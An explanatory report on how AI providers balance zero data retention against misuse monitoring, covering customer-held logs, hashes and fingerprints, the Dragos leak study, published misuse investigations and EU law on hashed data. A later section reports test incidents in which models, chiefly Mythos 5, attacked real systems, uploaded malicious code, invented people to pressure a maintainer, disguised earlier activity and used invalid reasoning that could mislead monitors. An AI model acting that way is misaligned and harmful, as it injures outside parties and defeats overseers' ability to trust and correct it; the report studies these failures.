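Anthropic applies its 30-day rule to Covered Models, its term for Claude Mythos 5, its successors and the matching versions of Claude Fable. The Fable versions use the same underlying model as Mythos with extra safeguards, mainly against misuse in hacking and biology. The rule did not affect consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already kept, but organisations with ZDR had to turn on retention for at least one workspace, a separate area of their account, to use a Covered Model. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the API returns an error when an organisation without retention sends a request to Fable 5.

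CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that financial institutions, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models because they believed storing proprietary data would violate privacy frameworks and the EU's data protection law. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes more practical objections from customers. A company that lets a new vendor hold its data has to notify its own customers and update its contracts. Some companies must also follow rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, and wanted any human reviewers to be their own staff.

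OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on August 19, ten weeks after Anthropic's rule took effect. Without naming Anthropic, OpenAI said that some recent models had required customers to let the provider keep sensitive content, and it presented its own system as a way to keep offering ZDR. It was then testing the system with a few customers, and The Next Web said the technical details were not yet public. OpenAI promised a white paper and the start of a wider release in September. It now offers Private Safety Processing as a retention setting, according to its documentation, which refers customers to a white paper and a setup guide.

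Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on September 1, alongside Fable 5.1. It had consulted more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with ordinary ZDR. Kovacs (2026) reported on November 24, in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, that the public beta had begun that month.

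Anthropic still requires 30 days' retention for Covered Models, although some coverage described the change as the end of the retention requirement. As The Stack points out, customers must still store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. They now choose where to store it. A bank that had kept no copy of its employees' prompts would have to start keeping one.

### Who stores, unlocks and reads the text

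Suppose an engineer at a bank asks an OpenAI model to examine some server records. Automated filters check that request on its own, as they did before 2026. Under ZDR with Private Safety Processing, the conversation then stays in storage that the bank has set up and controls. OpenAI's automated systems later read it together with related conversations and look for a pattern of misuse.

If they find one, the bank receives the full alert, while OpenAI's staff receive only its category and severity. OpenAI can use that information to decide whether to act against the account. The bank can investigate using its own records and, if it wants to appeal, choose what to show OpenAI. Customers who don't want to run the storage themselves could have OpenAI store the conversations, encrypted with the customers' own keys.

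EFS works similarly. The customer sets up storage with Amazon or Google, controls who can access it, and can encrypt it with its own keys. The conversation moves there after the model answers. Neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026). Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of this traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs that someone is using stolen login details.

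When the software finds possible misuse, it writes what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, a report that contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team can fetch the report from its own storage or have it sent to the software that collects its other security alerts. That team investigates, and Anthropic's staff don't review the conversation. For customers who reach Claude through Amazon Bedrock or the version Google manages, the cloud company runs the monitoring and the data never leave its environment.

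The table compares these systems with three arrangements in which the provider keeps the text. Two of the three are OpenAI settings that override ZDR for particular customers and models.

| Arrangement | Who stores the conversation | Which of the provider's staff can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | Anthropic or the cloud platform | A few approved reviewers, for example after an automated flag |
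| Anthropic EFS | Customer | None |
| OpenAI ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Customer | None, unless the customer shares it |
| OpenAI Private Retention | OpenAI, in encrypted logs | None, unless the law requires it |
| OpenAI Safety Retention | OpenAI, if a classifier flags it | Reviewers may read flagged content |

Even when the customer holds the key, the provider's monitoring software has to read the stored conversations, so the customer has to let it decrypt them. The key protects the text from the provider's employees and from a thief who copies the encrypted files, but an intruder who took control of the monitoring software might still be able to read everything it reads.

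Customers also give up some features. Under EFS, Anthropic doesn't accept new batch jobs, in which a customer submits many requests for later processing, or run the agents it normally hosts. Customers that use their own encryption key can't make a Covered Model reply in a guaranteed format. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but customers pay their cloud company to store and move the data.

### The case for keeping the text

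Both companies justify keeping the text by pointing to misuse that shows only across many requests. That is a reason to keep some record of each request, but not necessarily the text. A provider could keep a digest of each request and compare the digests later.

Even under zero data retention, Anthropic already keeps one kind of encoded record: the results of its safety classifiers, without the conversations they came from. A month of results could probably expose Best-of-N jailbreaking, which would produce a burst of flags on one account.

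The same record would be much less useful against an attack whose steps all look harmless. An intruder might ask for a list of common mistakes in setting up remote-access software, then for a script that checks a list of addresses, and the next day for a way to compress a folder and upload it. A system administrator might ask for the same things, so the classifier would score each request as low risk, and an embedding would place them among ordinary IT questions. But someone reading the full text might notice that the addresses belong to another company.

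A provider that stores text can also search it again when it learns of a new attack method. Old classifier results cover only the kinds of misuse the classifier was built to detect at the time. A digest such as an embedding is more flexible, but the encoding method determines in advance which details are kept. A 30-day window of stored text still can't show all of a campaign that lasts three months.

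The strongest reason to keep the text may be that a person can then check an alert. Anthropic told its customers that even as automated review improves, human reviewers help by confirming real misuse and clearing false positives. Such checks matter a lot when real cases are rare.

The safety signal that OpenAI receives is a very short digest. If there were 20 categories and four levels of severity, a signal could take only 80 values, or about six bits. A BinaryShield fingerprint has at least 768 bits. Nobody could reconstruct a prompt from six bits, but the signal can be more useful to an investigator than the fingerprint because software chose those bits after reading the whole exchange. A severe biological-weapons alert attached to a named hospital would still damage the hospital if it leaked, even if the alert was wrong.

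As with hash lists, users have to trust whoever chooses the categories. A provider that added a category for a political cause could learn, without reading any conversations, which customers' staff discussed it.

Digests might help detect misuse spread across customers whose conversations are stored separately. Suppose a criminal steals login details from four companies and uses each company's account for a different part of an attack. Software that reads one company's conversations at a time would have access to only one of the four parts. Anthropic says that some of the misuse it has seen involved stolen credentials, and Pogorelec cites an operation that targeted roughly 50 organisations. The OpenAI and Anthropic announcements don't describe comparing one customer's traffic with another's. Fingerprints like BinaryShield's could be shared between the stores, but they find reworded copies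 of a known attack, and the four parts of this one would not resemble one another.

Anthropic does keep exact hashes of prompts under ZDR, but for prompt caching. Many requests begin with the same long text, and caching lets the provider reuse its earlier processing of that text. Anthropic holds the cached work in memory, along with cryptographic hashes, until the cache expires. A related tool helps customers find out why a request failed to reuse the cache. It briefly keeps hashes and estimated token counts, instead of conversations, so that Anthropic can compare one request with the next.

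### When providers keep the text anyway

Both companies make exceptions to zero retention. For example, OpenAI can't leave the handling of suspected child-abuse images to the customer, because US law requires it to report apparent abuse material.

OpenAI can also make a model ineligible for ZDR for a particular customer if it tells the customer in writing beforehand. The customer may then fall under Private Retention (previously called Eyes Off), where OpenAI keeps the customer's conversations in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure and excludes them from human review unless the law requires it. This exception suggests that OpenAI can decrypt the logs if a court orders it to, which it couldn't do if only the customer had the key.

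Under Private Retention, OpenAI may keep flagged content and a sample of other requests for automated review. Sampling works well for detecting repeated misuse. If OpenAI kept one request in ten, someone who sent 300 variations of a jailbreak would leave about 30 of them in the logs. At the same rate, an attack split into five harmless-looking steps would be hard to detect, because the sample would have a 41% chance of including at least one step but only a one in 100,000 chance of including all five.

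OpenAI can impose Safety Retention where reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. If a classifier then flags a conversation as a possible violation, OpenAI may keep it and have staff read it. So in the cases OpenAI considers most dangerous, it wants the text as well as a category and severity. The written notice may limit what investigators learn, since a customer itself misusing the model would know about the change before it took effect.

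Anthropic says it may keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years under any arrangement, including ZDR, and may keep data whenever the law requires it. This appears to conflict with Pogorelec's report that, under EFS, Anthropic keeps no copy of a conversation once it has moved to the customer's storage. Either the two-year rule doesn't extend to EFS, or Anthropic can hold back a flagged conversation before the transfer.

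OpenAI stores some data for reasons unrelated to abuse. Its prompt cache may keep encrypted intermediate calculations on its machines for up to 24 hours. When a customer runs a long request in the background, OpenAI stores the response on disk for about ten minutes so that the customer can retrieve it. Under zero retention, a provider therefore doesn't routinely keep conversations, but traces of them can remain after the reply.

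### Objections to customer-held monitoring

Customer-held storage makes the customer responsible for investigating alerts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* tells security managers that staffing the alert queue is now their job. Large banks can manage this, and several asked for it. They already monitor their employees for insider threats, and Wells Fargo welcomed an arrangement where it keeps the logs and the keys while Anthropic runs the detection. A thirty-person company using the same model may have nobody to review alerts outside working hours.

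A harder case is a customer that is itself the attacker, such as a front company, because EFS would send the alert to that customer. OpenAI's design handles this better because OpenAI also receives a signal and can suspend the account. Both companies reduce the risk by admitting only customers they have approved.

But OpenAI may have only a category and a severity to decide whether to suspend a hospital whose researchers were studying a virus to develop a vaccine. To clear itself, the hospital would probably have to show OpenAI some of the conversations it had chosen ZDR to protect. This sharing is formally voluntary, as OpenAI says, but a customer that depends on the model for its daily work may not feel free to refuse.

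Customers also can only partly check what the provider does. With EFS, a customer's own audit log should record each time the monitoring software opens a stored conversation. It can't record what the software does with the text afterwards, or whether the provider kept another copy when the model first processed the request. Outside researchers and regulators can see even less, and have to rely on the companies' descriptions and any auditors they let in.

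Neither system changes anything for people with personal accounts. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's free, Go, Plus and Pro users keep their existing data settings, and that ZDR never applied to them. Anthropic's consumer plans also stay under ordinary retention. Investigators lose nothing, because the providers still have these conversations. But someone who asks a chatbot about a medical problem from a personal account doesn't get the zero-retention protection that a hospital can obtain for the same question.

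### Dragos's bait prompts

In November 2026 the security company Dragos published evidence that customers' prompts had been stolen from AI providers and that some providers had ignored zero data retention (ZDR) settings. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that Dragos planted bait in two million prompts and found breaches at three providers.

Each prompt contained strings that existed nowhere else, such as web addresses, passwords and keys to an Amazon cloud account. The account was empty, but if someone logged in, the researchers could tell which prompt had been read and look up which service had received it. Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, dates the test from July to November and describes two kinds of failure. Attackers had broken into at least three companies that run AI models, the earliest in mid-July, and none of them knew until Dragos contacted it. Intermediaries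 had also read prompts or passed them to companies that should never have seen them. Both kinds of failure occurred even with requests marked for zero retention.

McDaniel (2026), in *Dragos Canary Study*, notes that thieves tried the stolen keys within hours. McDaniel concludes that zero data retention (ZDR) is a promise and not a technical control. McDaniel's employer, GitGuardian, has an interest in that conclusion because it sells tools that find passwords and keys before they leak, but the evidence from Dragos supports it.

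Many of the affected prompts may have passed through several companies. A business can send requests to OpenRouter, which forwards them to whichever provider runs the chosen model, and the business may learn little about that provider. On November 22, OpenRouter removed three providers and withdrew ZDR eligibility from 125 endpoints, each one provider's access point for one model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that the theft went on for months. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), OpenRouter found no breach of its own systems and notified customers who might have been affected. It had not named the three providers by December 1.

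Bait can prove that somebody read a prompt, but it can't rule out that a prompt was read. It works only if the reader tries the keys, so it would miss a provider that quietly stored everything, or a spy who wanted business plans rather than cloud accounts. It also takes many prompts to find a small leak. If thieves used the bait from one in 10,000 prompts sent to a provider, a tester would need to send about 30,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of catching them. OpenRouter is adapting the method to keep testing, and an endpoint that lost its ZDR status will have to pass a validation check to regain it.

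Dragos tested for leaks, not misuse monitoring, so its results are not direct evidence about Private Safety Processing or EFS, but they are relevant to how much digests could protect. If the intruders copied stored conversations, keeping only hashes would have stopped them from getting credentials they could log in with, because a random cloud key is far too long to guess. If they were watching live requests, encoding the log would have made no difference, because the model has to receive the prompt in readable form.

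### Proving which software read the text

Confidential computing could replace some of these promises with evidence. In the USENIX talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali proposes using it for AI safety monitoring, along with encryption and remote attestation. Tetali leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, which builds privacy-preserving infrastructure. OpenAI and Anthropic did not mention confidential computing in their announcements of Private Safety Processing and EFS, and Tetali calls it an open area of exploration.

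Confidential computing uses processors that run a program in a protected, encrypted part of memory, which even the computer's owner can't easily read. Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check which program is running. The processor computes a hash of the program and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. Before releasing the key that decrypts its stored conversations, a customer's system would compare that hash with the hash of the monitoring program it had approved. If the provider had changed the program, the hashes would differ and the system would withhold the key.

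The customer would then know that only the approved program could read its conversations. Tetali argues that such mechanisms offer stronger and more auditable guarantees than policy alone, and could support strict safety checks without giving staff routine access to conversations.

Attestation can't show that the approved program is harmless. If a provider had included a hidden category from the start, the hash would still match. Somebody would have to inspect the program, but a provider has good reason not to publish its misuse filters, since attackers could practise against them. An independent auditor could inspect them privately, but customers would then have to trust the auditor. The hardware can also have flaws, and customers have to trust the manufacturer that certifies the chips.

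Tetali lists incidents, appeals and software updates among the unsolved problems. Appeals are difficult because the system is designed to prevent the provider's staff from seeing the data the program processed. Updates are difficult because a misuse filter needs frequent revision as attackers change their methods, and each revision has a new hash that someone must approve before customers' systems will release their keys.

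## What published misuse investigations relied on

OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on some of the misuse they have stopped, which describe part of the evidence their investigators used. None of the investigators worked from digests, so any judgment about which findings a digest could have supplied is an inference. The cases here date from 2025 and 2026. In two of them, the suspect was a model that attacked outsiders while researchers were testing it.

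### How the cases came to light

Several investigations began with tips from outside the company. OpenAI started looking into a scam operation in Cambodia after a lead from WhatsApp, according to its *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic found one of them, a Russian propaganda effort in the Central African Republic, after a tip from researchers who track the Wagner Group, and another, a political campaign in Kenya, after a tip from OpenAI.

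Digests can work well after a tip, because the provider can search for a message that a victim passed on. But scam messages tend to be short, and Krishna and colleagues' search of stored outputs missed most short texts that had been paraphrased.

Other cases began with an automated filter. In May 2026 one of Anthropic's biology filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus to spread more easily and evade the immune system. A filter like this checks each request as it arrives, so the provider's choice of what to store would matter only afterwards, when staff want to know who sent the request and what else they were doing.

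### Copied text and linked accounts

People who run influence operations publish what the model writes for them, so investigators can compare public text with the provider's records. On September 11, 2025, websites posing as independent local newsrooms published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of one another. Anthropic connected about 70 such sites through their shared hosting, traced them to a French advertising agency, and removed the Claude account used to write their articles. The sites had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, most of which drew little response.

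A provider with a hash of every output could have automatically identified any of those articles that the agency had published unchanged. Fingerprints might have matched the edited ones. They might also have identified the agency's prompts, which all specified the same format, exact character limits and three or four links per article, although many honest publishers use templates too.

Exact hashes can miss published text that came from Claude, as the case of four accounts that worked for Russian state media shows. One post on Sputnik Africa's X account matched Claude's text exactly, but the news agency RIA Novosti ran headlines with slight variations, which exact hashes would have missed. They would also have missed the post if the log held one hash per reply and the reply had contained anything else, such as a second draft.

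Digests would probably have been most useful against illicit distillation, the bulk collection of one model's answers to train another. The largest campaign Anthropic has measured came from operators it links to Alibaba. At the campaign's peak, they sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, or around 800 per account, and every request carried the same added instruction. A digest of that instruction would have linked the accounts, provided the log hashed passages separately and used one key for all customers. Account records also suggested coordination, since one group of nearly 5,000 accounts used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and connections routed through home internet addresses.

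Anthropic's attribution to Alibaba probably needed more than this. Anthropic reports that the same operators used Claude to help build Alibaba's internal systems for developing models, the kind of detail investigators learn by reading sessions.

### Account records and single conversations can mislead

In spring 2026 a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks, and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. For a month the hacktivist ran the campaign entirely on stolen API keys, switching between them so that the requests blended in with those of the keys' owners. Payment data and account names would have led an investigator to those owners. Fingerprints might have helped if, for example, an owner usually sent customer-service questions and the new requests looked nothing like them.

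The text of a conversation can be just as misleading. A China-based studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, these personas talked to at least 25,000 users. The instructions read like those of an ordinary role-play service, and Anthropic says no single exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it. It cites evidence that someone reading one flagged chat would not have had. The studio's developer documents described how the apps hid features from app-store reviewers, and the accounts were linked to networks that resell access to Claude.

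### Identity, success and purpose

Anthropic's 2026 report also describes an espionage group, which it calls GTG-10007, that targeted roughly fifty organisations. The group took student data from an education-technology company and citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Anthropic concluded that the operators probably lived in Changsha, in China's Hunan province, and identified two of them as undergraduates. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing at another.

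Anthropic doesn't explain how it first noticed the group or how it learned about the interviews. It most likely learned about them from the conversation text, because people ask chatbots for help with job applications. Such slips matter more now because, according to Anthropic, an attacker's skill no longer indicates who is behind an operation, since AI gives individuals abilities that once took a state-backed team. In another case, the users of three Iranian accounts hid their location with foreign phone numbers and private network connections, but repeatedly named their institutions and roles in conversation.

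Metadata would have revealed part of what the Hunan group did. Thirteen of its agents collected documents on a schedule and kept working while the operators were away. Timestamps and tool names would show this, but they would look much the same for a company running overnight reports. If the log held hashes of the web addresses that the agents contacted, an investigator could check whether a particular victim's address was among them, but could not have compiled the list of fifty from the hashes without first guessing the names.

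A digest is also poor evidence of whether an attack worked. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes a campaign that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It reports roughly 30 targets and a handful of successful intrusions, which the investigation validated. An investigator can only tell which attacks succeeded by seeing what the target's systems returned or by asking the target.

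In OpenAI's scam case, the accounts wrote romantic messages, faked investment screens and forged legal notices, as one would expect of a scam network. Some users also kept records of workers' debts and fines, and some conversations referred to detention and escape attempts. OpenAI's investigators may not have been looking for this evidence, which the company treats as a sign of human trafficking, though it could not establish any individual's circumstances. Someone searching digests for scam messages would have had no reason to search for escape attempts.

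Documents that users give a model can describe events outside the provider's service. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (February 2026) reported that a user associated with Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on covert campaigns against critics at home and abroad. OpenAI took the reports as evidence of a much larger effort. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) stresses that such activity is seldom confined to one platform, so one company's logs, of any kind, usually cover only part of it.

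In the chikungunya case, the researchers appeared to be civilians, but the grant application showed that the work would take place at a military institute. Anthropic's filter had blocked every request, but this detail led the company to investigate further. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude and used a ZDR service to hide what they wrote. Anthropic probably learned how the platform worked because its developers had also used Claude outside that service, through grey-market resellers and fake accounts. Later material from the same project described the changes to the virus as removing functions instead of adding them. A reader who knew the history could recognise the project, but a fingerprint of the new text might have matched harmless research.

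### Two incidents of model behaviour

Claude models broke into real organisations' systems in four incidents during tests of their hacking ability. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three of the incidents in July, after a scan of about 141,000 transcripts.

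In August, staff gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, came across transcripts that the scan had missed and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much larger search that followed. Software searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

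A plain record of outgoing connections could have done what the software did, and probably sooner, but it would not have distinguished a harmless web request from a break-in. The January incident was discovered about seven months late, so a company that deleted its transcripts after 30 days would never have found it. Anthropic had less reason to delete these transcripts because they came from its own tests, not customers.

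Finding out why the models attacked real targets took longer. In July, Anthropic thought they had believed the targets were simulated, as they repeatedly wrote in their reasoning. By September it had changed its mind. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Investigators showed the evidence from that run, one piece at a time, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of it to be signs of real systems. In its original reasoning, the model had clearly labelled only 1% that way.

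The investigators also edited the transcript to make it more obvious that the model was on the real internet, then ran the model again from that point. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on. It abandoned its route to the repository only when the investigators added an explicit statement that the system was live. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had acted recklessly.

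Investigators could not run these experiments from a digest, because they have to feed the transcript back to the model. But the text alone did not settle the matter, because the reasoning misled Anthropic's staff in July. Anthropic also found in testing that a new monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident for the same reason. Anthropic still trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions more than its other methods, partly because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

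The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, learned of its own incident from network traffic. On July 28, 2026, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The models, which staff had deliberately given internet access, had begun the unsanctioned behaviour on July 25. AISI's *Incident Report* says staff ended all test runs within an hour of the alert.

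Staff then scanned and read the transcripts of all 122 runs. They found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

A digest would have captured some of this. One agent posted messages offering to work with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used them. A hash of each message would have shown which runs had read it. But after someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A hash of the original could prove that the wording had changed, but couldn't recover the original text.

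In October AISI (2026) published a follow-up on how alignment failures, in which a model does not reliably act as intended, contributed to the incident. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the test in simulation. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The team found similar results in models from other companies and warns that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), a separate study of the same runs, reports unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 attempts.

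### The cases against the five questions

The table covers seven of these cases and the questions investigators usually ask. Each entry names the least revealing record that could plausibly have answered the question for that case. A dash means the findings above give no basis for a judgement. For the two model incidents, "account" means a test run.

| Case | Has this exact text appeared? | Who sent something similar? | What did one account do over time? | What did the model say or do? | Why? |
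|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake local news sites, 2025 | Exact hash | Fingerprint | Metadata | Fingerprint | Text, and still unclear |
| Espionage against about 30 targets, 2025 | – | – | Metadata | Text | Text |
| Distillation linked to Alibaba, 2026 | Exact hash | Fingerprint | Metadata | Text | Text |
| Scam network in Cambodia, 2026 | Exact hash | Fingerprint | Text | Text | Text |
| Espionage against about 50 targets, 2026 | – | Fingerprint | Metadata | Text | Text |
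| Claude in Anthropic's tests, 2026 | – | – | Metadata | Text | Text and experiments |
| Models in AISI's tests, 2026 | Exact hash | – | Metadata | Text | Text and experiments |

The entries for hashes and fingerprints apply only if someone already had a text to search for. "Metadata" means only that a pattern would have been visible, such as requests at all hours or an unexpected connection. Many innocent accounts would show the same pattern. For the scam network, even such a pattern seemed insufficient, because OpenAI's description relies on how the same group moved between romance, investment and gambling fraud.

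For the fake news sites, the last column is uncertain with or without the text. Anthropic suspected that the agency's customers had a stake in the conflict between Congo and Rwanda, but could not confirm who had paid for the articles. The fourth column is the exception in that row because the articles were public and could be checked against a digest. Stolen data and private scam messages rarely become public.

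### Which cases get published

These cases are a poor sample of misuse. Anthropic says the ones in its September report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. Novel cases probably require the most reading. Routine ones may end with an automatic ban that nobody writes up. Most of the dating studio's accounts belonged to reseller networks that Anthropic often removes through general checks for account abuse. If much misuse ends that way, the table exaggerates how often investigators need the text.

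Published investigations also leave out misuse that nobody noticed, and there is no way to know which kind of record would have exposed it. Storing conversation text doesn't guarantee that misuse will be found, as Anthropic's incomplete first scan of its own tests showed.

The companies also describe their evidence selectively. For seven of the nine influence operations in its report, Anthropic credits its own detections or investigations, usually without saying what they found. It has good reason to be vague, since attackers can read the report too. The missing details may well concern account and network data, because conversations make better illustrations than login records. If so, the reports understate how much metadata contributed.

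Anthropic also has a policy to defend. It concludes from its biology cases that safe access to such models requires some data retention, and three months earlier it had imposed a 30-day retention rule on customers of its most capable ones. The chikungunya case gives that conclusion some support, because ZDR did hide the scientists' requests. But the filter still blocked the grant application, and the platform's operator was back within days of the ban, so retention alone did not stop the project. Stored data also took a lot of judgement to interpret. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

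Outsiders can rarely check any of this. Some figures come from the criminals themselves, including OpenAI's estimate that the Cambodian network may have reached hundreds of people. Anthropic has been more open about its test incidents, publishing the Mythos 5 transcript and agreeing to give METR access to other transcripts and to its staff. A hash recorded when the test ended would let readers confirm that nobody had altered the published copy. The companies could not easily publish the conversations behind a misuse report, because those conversations often contain victims' personal data.

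## How the law treats encoded logs

The names of victims in a conversation, and much of what its participants write about themselves, are personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. A company that holds personal data needs a legal basis, may keep the data only as long as it needs them, and has to respond when people ask to see or delete them. None of this applies to anonymous data, so if a company's digests were anonymous, it could keep them indefinitely.

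### Hashes as pseudonyms

Data are pseudonymised if nobody can attribute them to a particular person without extra information, which the organisation has to store separately and protect. A hospital file that replaces patients' names with numbers is pseudonymised if the hospital locks away the list connecting the two. With a keyed hash, the key does the same job as the list. The GDPR treats pseudonymisation as a way to reduce risk and help a company meet its duties, but using it doesn't exempt the company from them.

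EU regulators have mostly treated hashing as pseudonymisation. The national data protection authorities did so in 2014, partly because an attacker can guess the original input. A legal commentary, *Potential solution*, objects that a paragraph of text is practically impossible to guess.

Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, took a more flexible view in *Introduction to the hash function as a personal data pseudonymisation technique* (2019). They ask companies to assess case by case whether hashing amounts to pseudonymisation or even anonymisation. The answer depends mainly on how predictable the original text was and what other information someone could link to the hash. In one of the paper's examples, reported by the law firm blog Inside Privacy, an attacker knows that the hashes are of Spanish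 phone numbers from one operator and so has far fewer numbers to try.

For a log of prompts, the information linked to the text probably matters more than how predictable the text is. Suppose an entry contains an account number, a time and the hash of a 400-word letter. Nobody could guess the letter, but the entry still records that a particular customer sent something at 2:02 p.m., and the company can check whether a given text was the one sent.

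In January 2025 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national data protection authorities, adopted guidelines on pseudonymisation for public consultation. According to PPC Land's *European data regulators release updated pseudonymisation guidelines for 2025*, the guidelines allow keyed one-way functions such as HMAC if the secret key is unpredictable enough. The EDPB (2025) stated that pseudonymised data remain personal data if someone could attribute them to a person using additional information. By this standard, a hospital that hashed its records under a strong key would still be sharing personal data if it gave the hashes to someone who would never see the key, but the EU's highest court rejected this reasoning eight months later.

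### Why the answer depends on who holds the key

The case concerned the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks. After Spain's Banco Popular failed in 2017, the SRB asked former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It received 23,822 comments from 2,855 people and passed 1,104 of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte. Each comment carried a random 33-digit code in place of a name, and only the SRB could connect the codes to names. Several investors complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

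In *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), the Court of Justice rejected the EDPS's argument that the comments were personal data for everyone because the information needed to identify the writers existed. The comments were still personal data for the SRB, which had the names. They might not be personal data for Deloitte, provided that it could not undo the coding or identify the writers in another way, such as by cross-checking the comments against other information. The Court set aside the lower court's judgment and sent the case back without deciding whether Deloitte met these conditions.

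The Court applied a separate privacy law for EU institutions in this ruling, but it interprets the two laws the same way. Suppose an AI provider replaces account numbers with random codes, hashes the prompts under a secret key and gives the result to an independent university. The provider can still trace each entry to a customer, so the entries are personal data for the provider. They may be anonymous for the university if it has no key and no other way to identify anyone. If the provider sent Bloom filters instead, the published attacks could also matter legally, because some of them recover names without the key.

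The key may also matter less for prompts than it did for the SRB's codes, which hid the writers' names but left their comments readable. A log of hashed prompts hides the text but usually leaves the account number readable, so a provider would also have to replace the account number to prevent identification.

Two other parts of the ruling favour users. The Court found that a personal opinion is necessarily linked to the person who holds it, so officials can decide that it concerns its author without analysing its content or purpose. Many prompts also express opinions. The Court also found that the SRB should have told investors about Deloitte when it collected their comments, whether or not the comments were still personal data once Deloitte had them. A provider that planned to share digests with other companies would probably have to tell its users too.

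### The limits in the 2026 draft guidelines

The EDPB applied the ruling in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), adopted in July. The public could comment on it until October 30, according to Covington's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), so the final version may differ. The draft accepts that the same data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, but several of its points would make it hard for an AI provider to benefit from this distinction.

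If a company handles data on another's behalf, the EDPB looks at whether the company giving the instructions can identify people. A cloud firm that stored keyed hashes for an AI provider would therefore be handling personal data even if only the provider had the key. The independent university in the earlier example would be judged on its own ability to identify people, because it decides for itself how to use the data. Hashes passed between departments of one company would probably still be personal data, since the company as a whole would have the key.

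Identifying someone doesn't require a name. In an example from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), several websites give an advertising firm codes derived from visitors' devices, without names, email addresses or internet addresses. The firm uses the codes to recognise the same people on different sites and choose their adverts, so the EDPB counts those people as identified. An abuse team does something similar when it finds that one coded account has sent fifty known attack prompts and suspends it. This is a basic difficulty for auditing from digests, because a log entry is unlikely to be anonymous for investigators who can act against the account behind it.

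A recipient's contractual promise not to identify anyone doesn't count as a legal prohibition, though it can support technical measures. A ban set by law can count, unless there is evidence that people are likely to ignore it. Someone who can legally obtain the extra information needed to identify people has a means of identification. Keyed hashes might be personal data for police who could legally demand the key, even if a university holding the same hashes could not identify anyone.

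The EDPB also considers whether thieves could identify people from the data. In its example, a media company gives a public authority data that only the company can trace to individuals. The authority would obey the law, but hackers could intercept the data and also break into the company's outdated servers for the information that identifies people. The company decides to improve its security before testing the data again. A provider that kept its hashes and its key on the same poorly protected server would have the same problem.

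Anonymous data can stop being anonymous as techniques improve, so the EDPB recommends rechecking it from time to time. This seems especially relevant to embeddings, since attacks on them now need far fewer examples than they did in 2023. The EDPB also treats a whole dataset as personal unless the protection works for everyone in it or the company handles the personal part separately. A log made up mostly of hashes of long, unguessable letters could therefore still count as personal data if it also includes hashes of short questions that can be guessed.

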